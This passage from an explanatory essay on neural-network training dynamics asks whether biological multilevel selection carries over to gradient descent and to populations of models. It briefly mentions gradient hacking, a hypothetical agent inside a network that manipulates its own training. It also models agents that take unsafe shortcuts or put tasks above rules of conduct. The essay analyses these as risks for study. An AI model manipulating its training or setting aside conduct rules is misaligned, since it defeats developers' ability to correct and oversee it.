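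The researchers told the two strategies apart by testing the network on sequences where every label was 0 or 1, chosen afresh each time, so labels memorised during training could not help. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and training accuracy was 100%. Most of these runs lasted 50 million updates, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

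Deeper networks lost the skill at about the same rate, while wider ones lost it more slowly. A moderate penalty on squared parameters seemed to prevent the loss for as long as the researchers trained the networks. Varma and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for grokking, that in-context learning is a general method and is therefore more efficient when there is enough data.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller network, which was given two labelled images before the one it had to label. The strategy that took over relied only partly on memory, because the network could recall the label it had learned for the character only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels, networks from early in training gave the label shown in the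 sequence, while networks from late in training gave the one they had learned.

The two strategies compete for the network's first layer but share its second. When the task allowed only in-context learning, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. The slower strategy had therefore helped to build in-context learning, which it later replaced. But if the slower strategy was already fully formed, in-context learning never appeared.

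A toy model shows why the faster strategy doesn't last. Let L1 be the error of in-context learning and L2 the error of the slower strategy. Leaving out a term that makes the two compete, the total loss is

L = (L1 + μ) · L2

Perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μ · L2, which training can reduce to zero by perfecting the slower strategy. In the simulation with μ = 0.1, in-context learning rises first, and then the slower strategy replaces it. With μ = 0, perfecting either strategy brings the loss to zero, and in-context learning, the faster of the two, stays.

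In the real network, a likely source of μ is that in-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, which is harder than attaching a character to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage in their 2025 experiments by putting an exact copy of the final image in the sequence. In-context learning then persisted, and a 12-layer network gave a similar result. This is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers changed only the part of the task identified using the toy model.

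Here, longer training did lead the network to the strategy with the lower loss. That strategy relied on memory, and its slightly lower loss was enough to decide the outcome after many updates. But the network became worse at new tasks, which the loss didn't measure. If developers had stopped training when the network was best at new tasks, its loss would have been slightly higher.

When the 2023 study came out, nobody had seen in-context learning fade in a large language model, and the study's researchers had not trained one. They found that having many classes, some much rarer than others, delayed the fading. Ordinary language has both properties.

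### What more training cannot settle

In both of these histories, the loss still differs between networks that answer every training example correctly, while a reward is often the same for all of them.

If the cheese had been in the corner in every episode, the corner-bound and goal-directed policies would have earned the same reward. Their free energies would differ only in the λ · log n term, which grows with n. If the simple and complex policies in the earlier example both had zero regret, the odds in favour of the simple one would be about n^10, or 10^20 after 100 episodes and 10^30 after 1,000. More experience therefore strengthens the ideal learner's preference for the simpler policy. In gradient training, only influences other than the reward, such as weight decay, can move the network from one policy to the other.

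Elliott and colleagues estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, for networks they had trained on both kinds of placement. The averages were about 103 for the corner-bound stage and 246 for the goal-directed one, so λ differed between the two policies even though they earn the same reward in these episodes. But the estimates for the goal-directed stage varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of about 149. Changing the episodes would distinguish the policies more reliably. If 1% of episodes had the cheese on a random square, the corner-bound mouse would fail in about 0.7% of all episodes, and longer training could then favour the goal-directed policy.

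Even when one policy earns more, the reward may rarely have any effect. With group-based advantages, a group contributes nothing if all its responses score the same. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that this happens in a group of eight is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

The share of groups that produce no update from the reward is under 1% when p, the model's chance of solving the problem, is 0.5, but 92% when p is 0.99 and 99.2% when p is 0.999. The share is the same for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts also produces an update from the reward in only 0.8% of groups.

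Exact gradients would not remove this slowdown. In the toy model of reasoning about reward, suppose that such reasoning always succeeds, the alternative always fails, and the learnability is 1. Reducing failures from 10% to 1% then takes about 95 units of time, and reducing them from 1% to 0.1% takes about 905. Each further tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as long as the one before.

Training on sampled responses also can't score behaviour that doesn't appear in the samples. If a model shows some behaviour in one response out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 independent responses contain no example of it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. It takes about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Until the behaviour is sampled, the reward can't directly reinforce or discourage it. Updates on other responses may still make it more or less common, because they change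 the same parameters.

A model that answers a million requests a day would show the same behaviour about 100 times a day. These figures also depend on the behaviour being equally likely on every prompt. If it occurs only in situations that are missing from training, extra responses to the existing prompts will not reveal it.

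## How far multilevel selection in biology carries over to gradient descent

Natural selection can favour a gene that harms the organism carrying it, but gradient descent mostly lacks the conditions that produce this conflict. Biologists explain the conflict by multilevel selection, in which selection acts on both entities and the groups they form, possibly in opposite directions. The view that parts of a network compete for their own survival draws on this idea. If circuits were related to a network as genes are to an organism, we should expect some harmful circuits to persist even under a correct reward. Some related effects do occur in networks, but for other reasons.

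### Selection within groups and between them

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference. These conditions aren't specific to organisms, so genes, cells and groups can meet them too.

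George Price, a self-taught population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that describes how selection changes the average of a trait, and later extended it to groups. Let Z be the share of a group's members that have the trait, and W the group's fitness, meaning the average number of offspring per member. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall share, Δz̄, satisfies

W̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W · ΔZ)

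where W̄ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The other term, an average over groups, describes how the trait's share changes inside each group, with fast-growing groups counting for more.

Suppose that one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another group of ten has 2. Cooperating raises the fitness of everyone else in the group but lowers the cooperator's own. Each individual's fitness is 2, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it cooperates.

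| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the group with more of them grows faster. The groups' fitnesses are 5.2 and 2.8, so the covariance between a group's fitness and its share of cooperators is 0.36, while the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing both terms by the average fitness of 4 shows that differences between groups raise the cooperators' overall share by 9 percentage points and differences within groups lower it by 4, for a net gain of 5.

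The gain is temporary if the groups stay separate. Under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 62% after three generations and falls below half by the seventh. By then nearly everyone belongs to the first group, where the share of cooperators is still falling. Cooperation can last in this model only if something keeps creating groups with different shares of cooperators, for instance by mixing the population and dividing it again unevenly.

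Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it doesn't by itself show what caused a change. The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses this problem in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Suppose cooperators always had 5 offspring and everyone else 3, whatever group they lived in. The group with more cooperators would still grow faster, and the equation would attribute 4.5 points of the change to differences between groups, even though group membership had no effect on anyone's number of offspring. Someone could likewise define the "fitness" of a circuit in a neural network as the growth of its influence and write a Price equation for it, but the equation would hold whether or not the circuits competed.

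### Genes that spread while harming their carriers

Meiotic drive is the clearest conflict between levels inside an organism. Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, and an egg or sperm receives one of them. If the two copies carry different versions of a gene, called alleles, each normally passes to half of the offspring, but an allele with meiotic drive passes to more than half.

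In house mice, males with one copy of a block of genes called the t haplotype often pass it to 90% or more of their offspring. Some genes in the block impair the swimming of all the male's sperm, and another protects the sperm that carry the block. Male fruit flies can likewise pass a chromosome region called Segregation Distorter to over 95% of their offspring. In maize, an altered form of chromosome 10 passes through the egg to about 70% of offspring, because it is more likely to end up in the one cell of four that becomes the egg.

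Many versions of the t haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies. Suppose males with one copy pass it on 90% of the time, females pass it on half the time, and one copy does no other harm. While the haplotype is rare, the share of mice carrying it grows by 40% per generation. The share stops growing when it reaches two thirds of adults, at which point 20% of all embryos die. Wild mice carry the haplotype less often than such simple models predict, but the calculation shows how a gene can spread without helping any mouse. In Price's terms, each mouse is a group of alleles, and selection within mice favours the haplotype while selection between mice opposes it.

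Other genes can limit this conflict by evolving to suppress the driving allele. Recombination, which exchanges stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes, also limits it, because it tends to separate alleles that would benefit from being inherited together at the expense of other genes. The alleles of the t haplotype stay together partly because inverted stretches of DNA suppress recombination between them.

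People who find the comparison with networks useful suggest two possible counterparts to a driving gene. One is an agent inside the network that understands training and manipulates it, as in gradient hacking. The other is a circuit that happens to resist change, which is closer to a driving gene because it needs no goals or understanding. Such a circuit seems most likely in parts of the network that gradients don't reach, or where any change to the circuit would raise the loss.

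### Why parameters differ from genes

Parameters don't meet Lewontin's conditions in the way genes do. They have different values, but they aren't competing versions of one another. If one parameter grows, the network doesn't gain copies of it or lose any other parameter. An update changes an existing parameter, so no offspring inherits its value.

Circuits come closer to being units of selection, because their influence on the output can grow or shrink. A circuit could qualify under a looser definition that counts persistence as well as reproduction. But to explain a harmful circuit as biologists explain the t haplotype, we would also need a mechanism by which it gains influence independently of its effect on the network's score.

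Ordinary training has only one network, so the covariance between groups in Price's equation is zero and all the change happens within the group. In the example with cooperators, change within a group favoured the members who contributed least, but in gradient descent it generally improves the whole network's score, because every parameter's update uses the gradient of the same loss.

A short calculation makes this precise. Let gi be the derivative of the loss L with respect to parameter i, and let η be the step size. Gradient descent changes that parameter by −η·gi. For a small enough step, the change in the loss is approximately

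ΔL ≈ Σi gi · (−η · gi) = −η · Σi gi²

To first order, a gradient descent step changes the shared loss by a sum with one term per parameter. Parameter i contributes −η·gi², where η is the learning rate and gi is the gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter. This term can't be positive, so to first order no parameter's own update raises the loss. The same is true of any set of parameters, so the result holds wherever we draw a circuit's boundaries. In the mouse, by contrast, the t haplotype's gain in transmission directly disadvantages the male's other alleles.

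The calculation also helps with circuits that seem protected because disturbing them would raise the loss. Suppose one part of a network adds an error a to the output and another part subtracts b, in a rough imitation of a poison and its antidote. Let the loss be

L = (a − b)² + 0.01 · (a² + b²)

where the last term is a small cost of having both parts. If a and b are both 5, the loss is 0.5. Removing only the part that subtracts b would raise it to 25.25. A search that could only delete one part at a time would therefore never remove that part first, nor could it remove the other. Gradient descent shrinks both together. Under gradient flow they halve about every 35 units of time, and the loss falls throughout.

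A harmful circuit that declines slowly could still outlast a training run. It might also share its parameters with a useful circuit so completely that any small change that reduces the harm does more damage elsewhere. The harmful circuit would then persist because of what the useful one contributes, which is different from meiotic drive.

### Exceptions to the first-order argument

The calculation assumes a small step, and larger steps can raise the loss through interactions between parameters. Take the loss

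L = (x + y − 1)²

starting from x = y = 0, where it equals 1. Both derivatives are −2, so a step size of 0.75 raises each parameter by 1.5. If only x changes, the loss falls to 0.25, and the same happens if only y changes. If both change, x + y becomes 3 and the loss rises to 4.

Each update alone lowers the loss by 0.75, so two independent updates would lower it by 1.5. The interaction between them adds 4.5, for a net rise of 3. But neither parameter gains at the other's expense. Both updates move the parameters toward the same total, and together they overshoot it. A step size of 0.25 would have brought the loss to zero in one step.

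Noise creates another exception. Suppose that half of the examples have the loss (x − 1)² and half have (x + 1)². The average loss is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 1. If a batch contains only an example of the first kind, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves x from 0 to 0.2. This lowers the loss on that example from 1 to 0.64 but raises the average loss to 1.04. Such errors often cancel over many batches, but Chen and colleagues showed that noise can also hold parameters where the loss is higher.

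The argument still holds when each parameter has its own step size, as long as every step size is positive, but other features of modern optimisers complicate it further. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the current one, can for a while move a parameter in the direction that raises the current loss. Weight decay adds −ηλθi to the update of a parameter θi, so it contributes −ηλθi·gi to the change in the loss. This contribution is positive when the parameter and its gradient have opposite signs, meaning that the loss alone would have made the parameter larger in magnitude. But plain gradient descent with weight decay still minimises one shared function, the loss plus a penalty on squared parameters, so it doesn't give each part a separate objective.

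Gradient clipping limits the size of each update. It usually shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't reverse any of them, but it can protect a component with very large weights by slowing its removal. With plain gradient descent, a maximum gradient length of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 100 needs at least 100,000 updates to reach zero.

A real conflict of interest becomes possible when developers train separate parts on separate losses. If a part x follows the gradient of its own loss ℓ, its contribution to the change in the shared loss L is

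−η · (∂L/∂x) · (∂ℓ/∂x)

which is positive whenever the two derivatives have opposite signs. The part can then improve by its own measure while making the whole worse, as a driving allele does. Generative adversarial networks contain such a conflict by design. One network generates images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and an improvement in either can raise the other's loss. Developers introduce this conflict deliberately, so it doesn't support the idea that ordinary circuits acquire separate interests during training on a single loss.

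The remaining exception arises when a network influences its own training data. Suppose the loss is (θ − d)² and the target d depends on what the network did, with d = 1 + 2θ. At θ = 0, the target and the loss are both 1. If training treats the target as fixed, a step of size 0.25 moves θ to 0.5, which would reduce the loss to 0.25. But the target then moves to 2, so the loss on the new data is 2.25. The loss rose because the update didn't include the network's effect on its future data. The policy-gradient rule includes the effect of a policy's actions on its reward within an episode, but not every effect on later training, such as which tasks the developers choose next.

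### Hitchhiking genes and shared parameters

Other parallels with biology don't require conflict between levels. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described one in *The Hitch-Hiking Effect of a Favourable Gene* (1974). When a favourable mutation spreads, it carries nearby variants on the chromosome along with it, including neutral ones. The effect weakens with distance, because recombination is more likely to separate variants that are further apart.

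The more often recombination separates a neighbouring gene from the favourable mutation, the fewer organisms end up with the first mutant's copy of that gene. In a population of N organisms with one set of chromosomes each, let s be the mutation's advantage and r the chance per generation that recombination separates it from the neighbouring gene. By a standard approximation, once every organism has the mutation, the fraction whose neighbouring gene also descends from the first mutant is about N^(−r/s). In a population of 100,000 with an advantage of 5%, this fraction is about 89% if r is 1 in 2,000 and 32% if r is 1 in 200.

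Genetic hitchhiking has a close parallel in neural networks, where an update can carry a trait that the reward never measured, as in subliminal learning. The two behaviours are linked by overlap in the parameters that produce them, rather than by closeness on a chromosome. Hitchhiking is therefore a better guide than meiotic drive to how a network might acquire an unwanted habit under a correct reward, since the habit doesn't have to do anything to favour itself.

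The lack of recombination limits natural selection in a way that it doesn't limit gradient descent. Suppose an asexual organism has one mutation that raises its fitness by 3% and another that lowers it by 2%. The organism is about 1% fitter overall, so both mutations can spread together. Recombination could separate them, which would give natural selection a chance to favour the first and remove the second. Gradient descent can do this without recombination, because it calculates a separate derivative for every parameter and can strengthen one while weakening another in the same step.

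In reinforcement learning, good and bad steps in one response share the same advantage, much as linked genes share the fate of one organism. So the comparison with linked genes applies better to the actions in a response than to the network's parameters.

### The survival of the flattest

*Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates Leads to Survival of the Flattest* (2001), by Claus Wilke, Richard Lenski and colleagues, reports another parallel in self-replicating computer programs. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at several mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program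 won once the mutation rate was high enough.

The slower programs tolerated mutations better. Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies for every copy a slow one makes, but 90% of mutations destroy the fast program and only 30% destroy the slow one. With an average of U mutations per copy, the rates at which they produce working copies are proportional to

fast: 1.5 · e^(−0.9U)

slow: 1 · e^(−0.3U)

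The fast program wins when U is below about 0.68, and the slow one wins when U is above it. The outcome depends on the average success of a program and its mutants, so a lower but flatter peak can beat a higher, sharper one.

The preference for flat peaks among Wilke and colleagues' evolving programs resembles the tendency of optimisers to favour flat minima, but the causes are different. The programs formed a population spread around each peak, and each program's descendants sampled its surroundings, whereas gradient descent has a single parameter vector. Cohen and colleagues found that a finite step size limits sharpness even when each step uses every training example and there is no random noise, so the limit can't depend on a scattered population. Noisy gradients may add an effect closer to the biological one. In either process, the preference for flatness can outweigh a difference in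 score, and it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations.

### Small effects and the noise floor

An ambitious recent attempt to apply multilevel selection to networks is *Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 post that its author wrote in the MATS research programme. It calls its account coalitional Darwinism. The account begins with a limit on how precisely natural selection works. In a finite population, chance changes the frequencies of variants, so a small advantage s has a reliable effect only if

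|s| · N ≥ 1

where N is the effective population size. Suppose a new mutation gives an advantage of 0.1% in a population with one set of chromosomes per organism. If N is 500, a standard formula gives it a 0.32% chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 0.2% for a neutral mutation. If N is 100,000, it is about 200 times as likely as a neutral mutation to do so. The threshold is gradual, but the difference between the two populations is large.

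The post uses this noise floor to explain how separate replicators could combine into a new individual. Suppose cooperators do worse than defectors within each patch of habitat, but patches with many cooperators do better overall. A patch might evolve ways to keep outsiders out, suppress defectors that arise by mutation, and limit internal competition. If its members then reproduce only together, the patch becomes a unit of selection. This differs from the usual idea of group selection because the members need not be related, and because policing has already aligned most of their interests. Selection on the patch can also act on variation that makes little difference to the members, without directly opposing them.

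The policing would remain incomplete. Suppose a member gains an advantage s by a change that costs the whole r·s. Selection among members can favour the change if s is at least 1/Nmember, where Nmember is their effective population size. Selection among wholes can't reliably remove it if r·s is at most 1/Nwhole. The change can therefore persist when

1/Nmember ≤ s ≤ 1/(r · Nwhole)

With a million members, a thousand wholes and r = 1, this covers advantages between 0.0001% and 0.1%. *Fruit of Preterition* argues that the resulting conflict can be useful, because slightly harmful variants supply variation for later adaptation. It adds that more selection pressure does not necessarily make an organism steadily more coherent.

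The author wants the account to apply to circuits in language models but calls it an elaborate metaphor for neural networks and leaves the mathematics to later posts. The author claims only that effects of this kind can exist in principle, not that every biological example is correct. The author also speculates that policing in a language model might take the form of circuits that detect anomalies.

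The missing mathematics matters because the two sides of the inequality don't transfer equally well. The upper limit has a plausible counterpart in gradient descent, since a component may persist for a long time if its harm is small compared with the noise in the gradients. The lower limit requires the component to gain something by harming the whole. By the first-order argument, a shared loss provides no such gain, so the component is a small flaw that training fails to remove rather than a competitor.

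Even the noise floor has to be derived again for gradient descent. In a population, drift eventually eliminates all variants but one, so a small advantage has limited time to act. Most parameters have no equivalent endpoint, so given enough updates, a very weak, steady push can outweigh independent noise. A true floor would exist only if something ended the process, such as a falling learning rate, a policy that stops sampling one of its options, or noise that drives a neuron's weights to zero and keeps them there.

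The post's idea that long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor does have a direct counterpart in training. Suppose a tribe can live in a garden where its numbers multiply by 10 in 99% of generations and fall to zero in the rest, or on a heath where they always multiply by 1.1. The garden has by far the higher average growth factor, but its average logarithm is minus infinity, and a tribe that always lives there has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 generations. For the same reason, a parameter that noise multiplies by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance typically shrinks towards zero. Repeated multiplication is enough to cause this, even without a population of parameters.

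### Can evolution be modelled as gradient descent?

A more general defence of the analogy tries to show that natural selection, under certain assumptions, follows a gradient. Suppose a parent with genome x produces a mutant x + m. The mutation m is very small and equally likely in every direction, with variance σ² along each. Let g be the gradient of fitness, and suppose the mutant replaces its parent with probability

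½ + k · (g · m)

where k is a constant that measures the strength of selection. The average change in the genome is the average of m times this probability. The part with ½ cancels, because m and −m are equally likely, and the rest gives

average change = k · σ² · g

On average, evolution therefore takes a small step in the direction that increases fitness fastest, as gradient ascent would.

This derivation is correct for the model but gives the analogy limited support. The model assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome of a fixed number of continuous values, and only one surviving lineage. It leaves out recombination, separate species and conflict between genes. An extension allows a larger population with recombination, but it also assumes that fitness doesn't depend on which other variants are present. Neither version can represent the t haplotype. The derivation therefore compares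 gradient descent only with a simplified form of evolution that lacks the conflicts between levels that interest us here.

If mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient can give the average evolutionary step a direction, so it is not very surprising that this step points the same way as gradient descent on average. The noise in the two processes differs. When two parameters respond to the same feature of the data, a random batch may push both up or both down, even if neither has any average gradient. Independent random mutations don't reproduce that correlation.

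Gradient descent is also much more efficient than random mutation. In a space with a million parameters, a random mutation's component along the gradient is typically about 0.1% of the mutation's length, whereas a step of gradient descent lies entirely along the gradient.

### What evolution selects, and what training changes

Quintin Pope objects to a different part of the analogy, arguing that comparing training with evolution confuses a process that adjusts the starting point for learning with one that does the learning. In each generation, Pope points out, animals perform billions of steps of learning in total, but what they learned is lost when they die, and reproduction only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent keeps what the network learns and builds on it at the next update.

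The researcher Steven Byrnes gave a similar answer when CuriousApe11 (2023) asked about the comparison on the forum LessWrong, in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. He thinks evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime, including the brain's architecture and reward function. He also mentions a rival school, which includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. The objection is weaker if this school is right, because evolution would have shaped more of the mind's content directly.

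The claim that each generation loses everything it learned is also too strong for species with culture, such as humans, who pass on knowledge without changing their genes. Even if evolution is a poor guide to how quickly AI abilities will grow, it might still help answer other questions. For multilevel selection, Pope's objection matters mainly because it weakens arguments from human motives. It doesn't apply to meiotic drive, a conflict between genes that doesn't depend on what any animal learns.

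Selective breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose which behaviour to favour and control the animals' surroundings, much as developers choose rewards and training data. Dogs evolved under pressure to behave well around people in particular settings, not to pursue reproduction in every setting. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, so a selection process can produce fairly dependable behaviour even if the animals have no concept of what their breeders were selecting for.

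A breeder who selects for one trait may also change others that share its genes, and training may have similar side effects. But breeders wait for useful variation to appear and then judge whole animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly. Learning within a human brain is closer to training in this respect, although people can't freely redesign the brain's reward system. Each comparison misses some features of training, so none can replace experiments on networks.

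### Where populations of models exist

Lewontin's conditions can hold for whole models even if they don't hold for parameters. In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, many networks train at the same time. Periodically, networks that perform badly copy the parameters and settings of better ones, then vary the settings. The networks differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit their parameters, so this is selection in a fairly literal sense. The copies also inherit what earlier networks learned, unlike the animals in Pope's argument.

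Such a population can also have opposing pressures at two levels. Suppose ten networks differ in how often they take an unsafe shortcut. Two take it in 10% of tasks, six in 20% and two in 30%, for an average of 20%. Developers replace the two worst networks with copies of the two best, which lowers the average to 16%. If further training then raises every network's rate by 3 points, the average becomes 19%. In Price's equation, selection between networks contributes −4 points and training within them contributes +3.

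Choosing among checkpoints is a simpler form of selection. It becomes cumulative if developers start the next round of training from the chosen checkpoint, because later models then inherit its parameters. Either way, the choice carries little information compared with a whole training run. Picking one of 1,000 checkpoints provides at most about 10 bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. This may be enough to reject a checkpoint with an obvious fault, but not to correct thousands of small faults separately.

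Copying after release could also create selection. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a lineage of AI agents, meaning a population of copies with the same policy. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it are copied again.

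Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A copy is most likely to be rewarded if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five generations on average. Brennan and colleagues prove that the lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though a copy under this policy is rewarded only 68% of the time.

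Departing from this balance reduces the lineage's log growth rate by the KL divergence between the environment's reward frequencies and the lineage's choices. If 90% of copies chose the task, the reduction would be about 0.044 per generation, and after 100 generations the lineage would typically be about 1% as large as one that kept the balance. This balance is best only if all copies share the same risk in each generation. If each copy faced its own independent chance of reward, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task. When the risk is shared in only half of the generations, the lineage does best if 88% of copies choose the task.

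When a test environment rewards only the task, selection favours lineages that always choose the task, and those lineages fail when conduct starts to matter. Brennan and colleagues therefore argue that the environment in which people copy and discard agents is part of the alignment problem. Their experiments with small networks illustrate the theory but don't show that deployed language models behave this way.

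How well the model fits real deployment depends mainly on inheritance. Many instances of a language model run on identical parameters, so shutting down one that behaved badly removes no variant from the population. Selection needs something that varies between instances and that later copies inherit, such as stored memories, agent settings or separately trained parameters. Successful behaviour can also spread if developers train new models on the records of successful agents, although that training would again use gradient descent.
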